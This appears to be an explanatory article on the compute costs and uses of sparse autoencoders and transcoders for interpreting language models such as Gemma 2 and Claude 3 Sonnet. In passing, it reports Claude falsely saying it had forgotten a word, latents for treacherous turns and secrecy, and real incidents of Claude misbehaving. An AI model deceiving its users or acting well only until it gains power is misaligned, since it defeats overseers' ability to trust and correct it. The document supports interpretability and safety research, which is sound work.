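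Templeton and colleagues think even their SAEs are probably "orders of magnitude short" of covering every concept in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimate that covering every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which they say "won't be tenable".

Chris Olah roughly estimated the gap in a July 2024 update from Anthropic. The largest SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would imply at least a hundred times as many concepts as the 13 million or so already found. Training a dictionary 100 times as wide would take about 2,000 times as much compute if compute grows as n^1.65, and 10,000 times as much if it grows as n².

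Olah compares these rare concepts to dark matter, because researchers may never be able to observe them directly. But the estimate is based on what Claude can say about a city, which doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for each coffee shop. The model might represent many shops as combinations of more common concepts, so a complete dictionary could be much smaller.

### A user with labelled examples

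For someone who can label a thousand texts for a concept, a linear probe is nearly always the better method to try first. Running the first half of Gemma 2 9B on a thousand texts of 100 tokens takes about 9 × 10^14 FLOPs, and fitting the probe adds very little. Training a million-latent SAE takes about 800,000 times as much compute, and the probe will usually detect the concept better.

The best argument for the SAE is that one dictionary serves many purposes. Templeton and colleagues point out that training it is a one-time cost that produces millions of latents, while each probe needs its own set of examples. Counting only compute, the SAE would break even at about 800,000 probes, but writing and checking examples often costs more than compute.

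An SAE may also help when there are only a few examples. In several case studies, Templeton and colleagues used the same handful of prompts to find a latent and to calculate a direction from the difference in activations. They couldn't interpret the calculated directions from the texts that matched them best, and in most cases steering with these directions failed where steering with the latent worked. They don't claim that this holds with more data, and in AxBench, which had more examples per concept, such directions steered better than SAE latents. If the concept is common, an SAE doesn't need a million latents to help when examples are few.

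Running the full encoder of a million-latent SAE afterwards adds about 7.5 billion FLOPs per token, roughly 40% of a complete forward pass through Gemma 2 9B. With 16,384 latents, it adds less than 1%. With JumpReLU, anyone who needs only one latent can avoid most of this compute, because each latent has its own threshold and checking it takes one dot product, the same as a linear probe. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on the values of all the others.

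### A user searching for unknown concepts

Here a wider SAE provides something that a probe can't. An SAE with 64 times as many live latents should find concepts about 64 times rarer. Training it takes 256 times as much compute on Google's schedule, and about 1,000 to 4,000 times as much if it gets all the tokens it needs.

Whether a million-latent dictionary is worth training depends on how rare the unknown concept is. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. They found a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum value, Claude's response included the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget. They say they might not have thought to look for this concept in advance.

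That latent came from the 1-million-latent SAE, the narrowest of the three, as did latents for secrecy and honesty. The examples from the 34-million-latent SAE include latents for biological weapons, scam emails and treacherous turns, in which someone behaves well until they have enough power. This suggests that broad concepts relevant to safety may not need the widest dictionary, but the comparison was not controlled, and the smaller SAEs may have had latents similar to those in the 34-million-latent SAE.

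Gao and colleagues had a similar experience with a much narrower SAE for GPT-2 small, which had 131,072 latents. They ranked the latents by their estimated effect on the relative probability of certain next words, and quickly found latents for profanity and child sexual content. Clamping the profanity latent to negative values reduced swearing.

Both searches started from prompts, so the researchers had to read only a few latents. Explaining every latent in advance takes far more work. If a language model with 100 billion active parameters reads 2,000 tokens for each latent, explaining a million of them takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, more than half the compute needed to train the SAE densely. The token count is a guess, but the estimate shows that explanations can take up a major part of the total compute.

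### A user tracing circuits

A circuit is the set of components through which a model produces a particular behaviour. Tracing one requires SAEs at many layers, so for this purpose many small SAEs are more useful than one wide one. The compute needed to train one million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B could instead train 256 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, enough for two at each of the three locations in all 42 layers.

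However, narrow SAEs leave larger errors, which build up when a researcher replaces activations at several layers. An intermediate width is probably best. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents at each of those 126 locations would take about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOPs in total on Google's schedule, or 1.4% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. A million latents at every location would take about 22%. Google chose the intermediate option for Gemma 2 9B, releasing SAEs with 16,384 and 131,072 latents at every location.

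Circuit researchers also use transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP sublayer from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers. According to McDougall and colleagues, the number of weights in such multi-layer dictionaries and the compute for ordinary training both grow with the square of the number of layers. Sparse kernels make the compute roughly proportional to the number of layers but don't reduce the number of weights. Google released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with about 256,000 or 512,000 latents.

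On a test prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the model's answer. Connecting the layers may therefore help this user more than widening each dictionary.

### Cheaper ways to get rare latents

OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested combining SAEs with a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each input to one of many subnetworks. Switch SAEs use this design. One with 64 experts of 16,384 latents each has a million latents in total, but needs little more compute per token than an SAE with 16,384 latents.

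This doesn't reduce the need for data. If every expert needs 4 billion tokens, the router has to distribute 256 billion. Training the experts would take only about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, but running Gemma 2 9B on that much text would take 2.3 × 10^21. The dictionary also takes up as much memory as before, and a concept that occurs in inputs to several experts may need a latent in each.

Kronecker-factored SAEs make the encoder smaller by computing each latent from a pair of readings, each taken along one encoder direction. Two groups of 32 readings give 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, so 64 encoder directions can control 1,024 latents. A million latents then need 65,536 encoder directions, one-sixteenth of the usual number. However, a latent can't respond to an arbitrary direction, because it shares both of its readings with many other latents. The design therefore suits concepts that are natural combinations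 better than unrelated ones.

Training an SAE on a narrower range of text makes the rare concepts in that range more frequent. Suppose that chemistry makes up 0.1% of ordinary text and that a chemical concept appears once in 10 million tokens, only in chemistry text. A general SAE would need about 10 million live latents to cover it. In chemistry text alone, the concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, so 16,384 latents could be enough. This works only if the number of latents needed depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's own training data, which is still uncertain. Such an SAE is also little use for finding anything unexpected outside its subject, and 4 billion tokens of suitable text may not exist.

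Reusing a released dictionary requires fewer resources than any of these. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 are still available alongside those for Gemma 3, so a researcher who can work with these models only has to run the SAEs. Million-latent versions exist for a few layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and of every Gemma 3 model. Someone with a modified model can also start from released weights. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, fine-tuning existing SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones.

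### Changing priorities at the labs

The two labs that released or described the largest collections have since moved away from trying to list everything a model represents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, which the team released the same month, McDougall and colleagues write that they are interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited" about basic research into new kinds of SAE.

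Anthropic made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that Claude has misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what it was representing when it acted.

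These aims weaken the case for a billion-latent dictionary, but not for every wide dictionary. Unlabelled latents help most when the relevant concepts aren't known in advance, as when someone investigates an incident. But an investigator needs only the concepts active in a limited set of transcripts, and an SAE of moderate width, fine-tuned on similar transcripts, may find them with far less compute than training a wider general dictionary.
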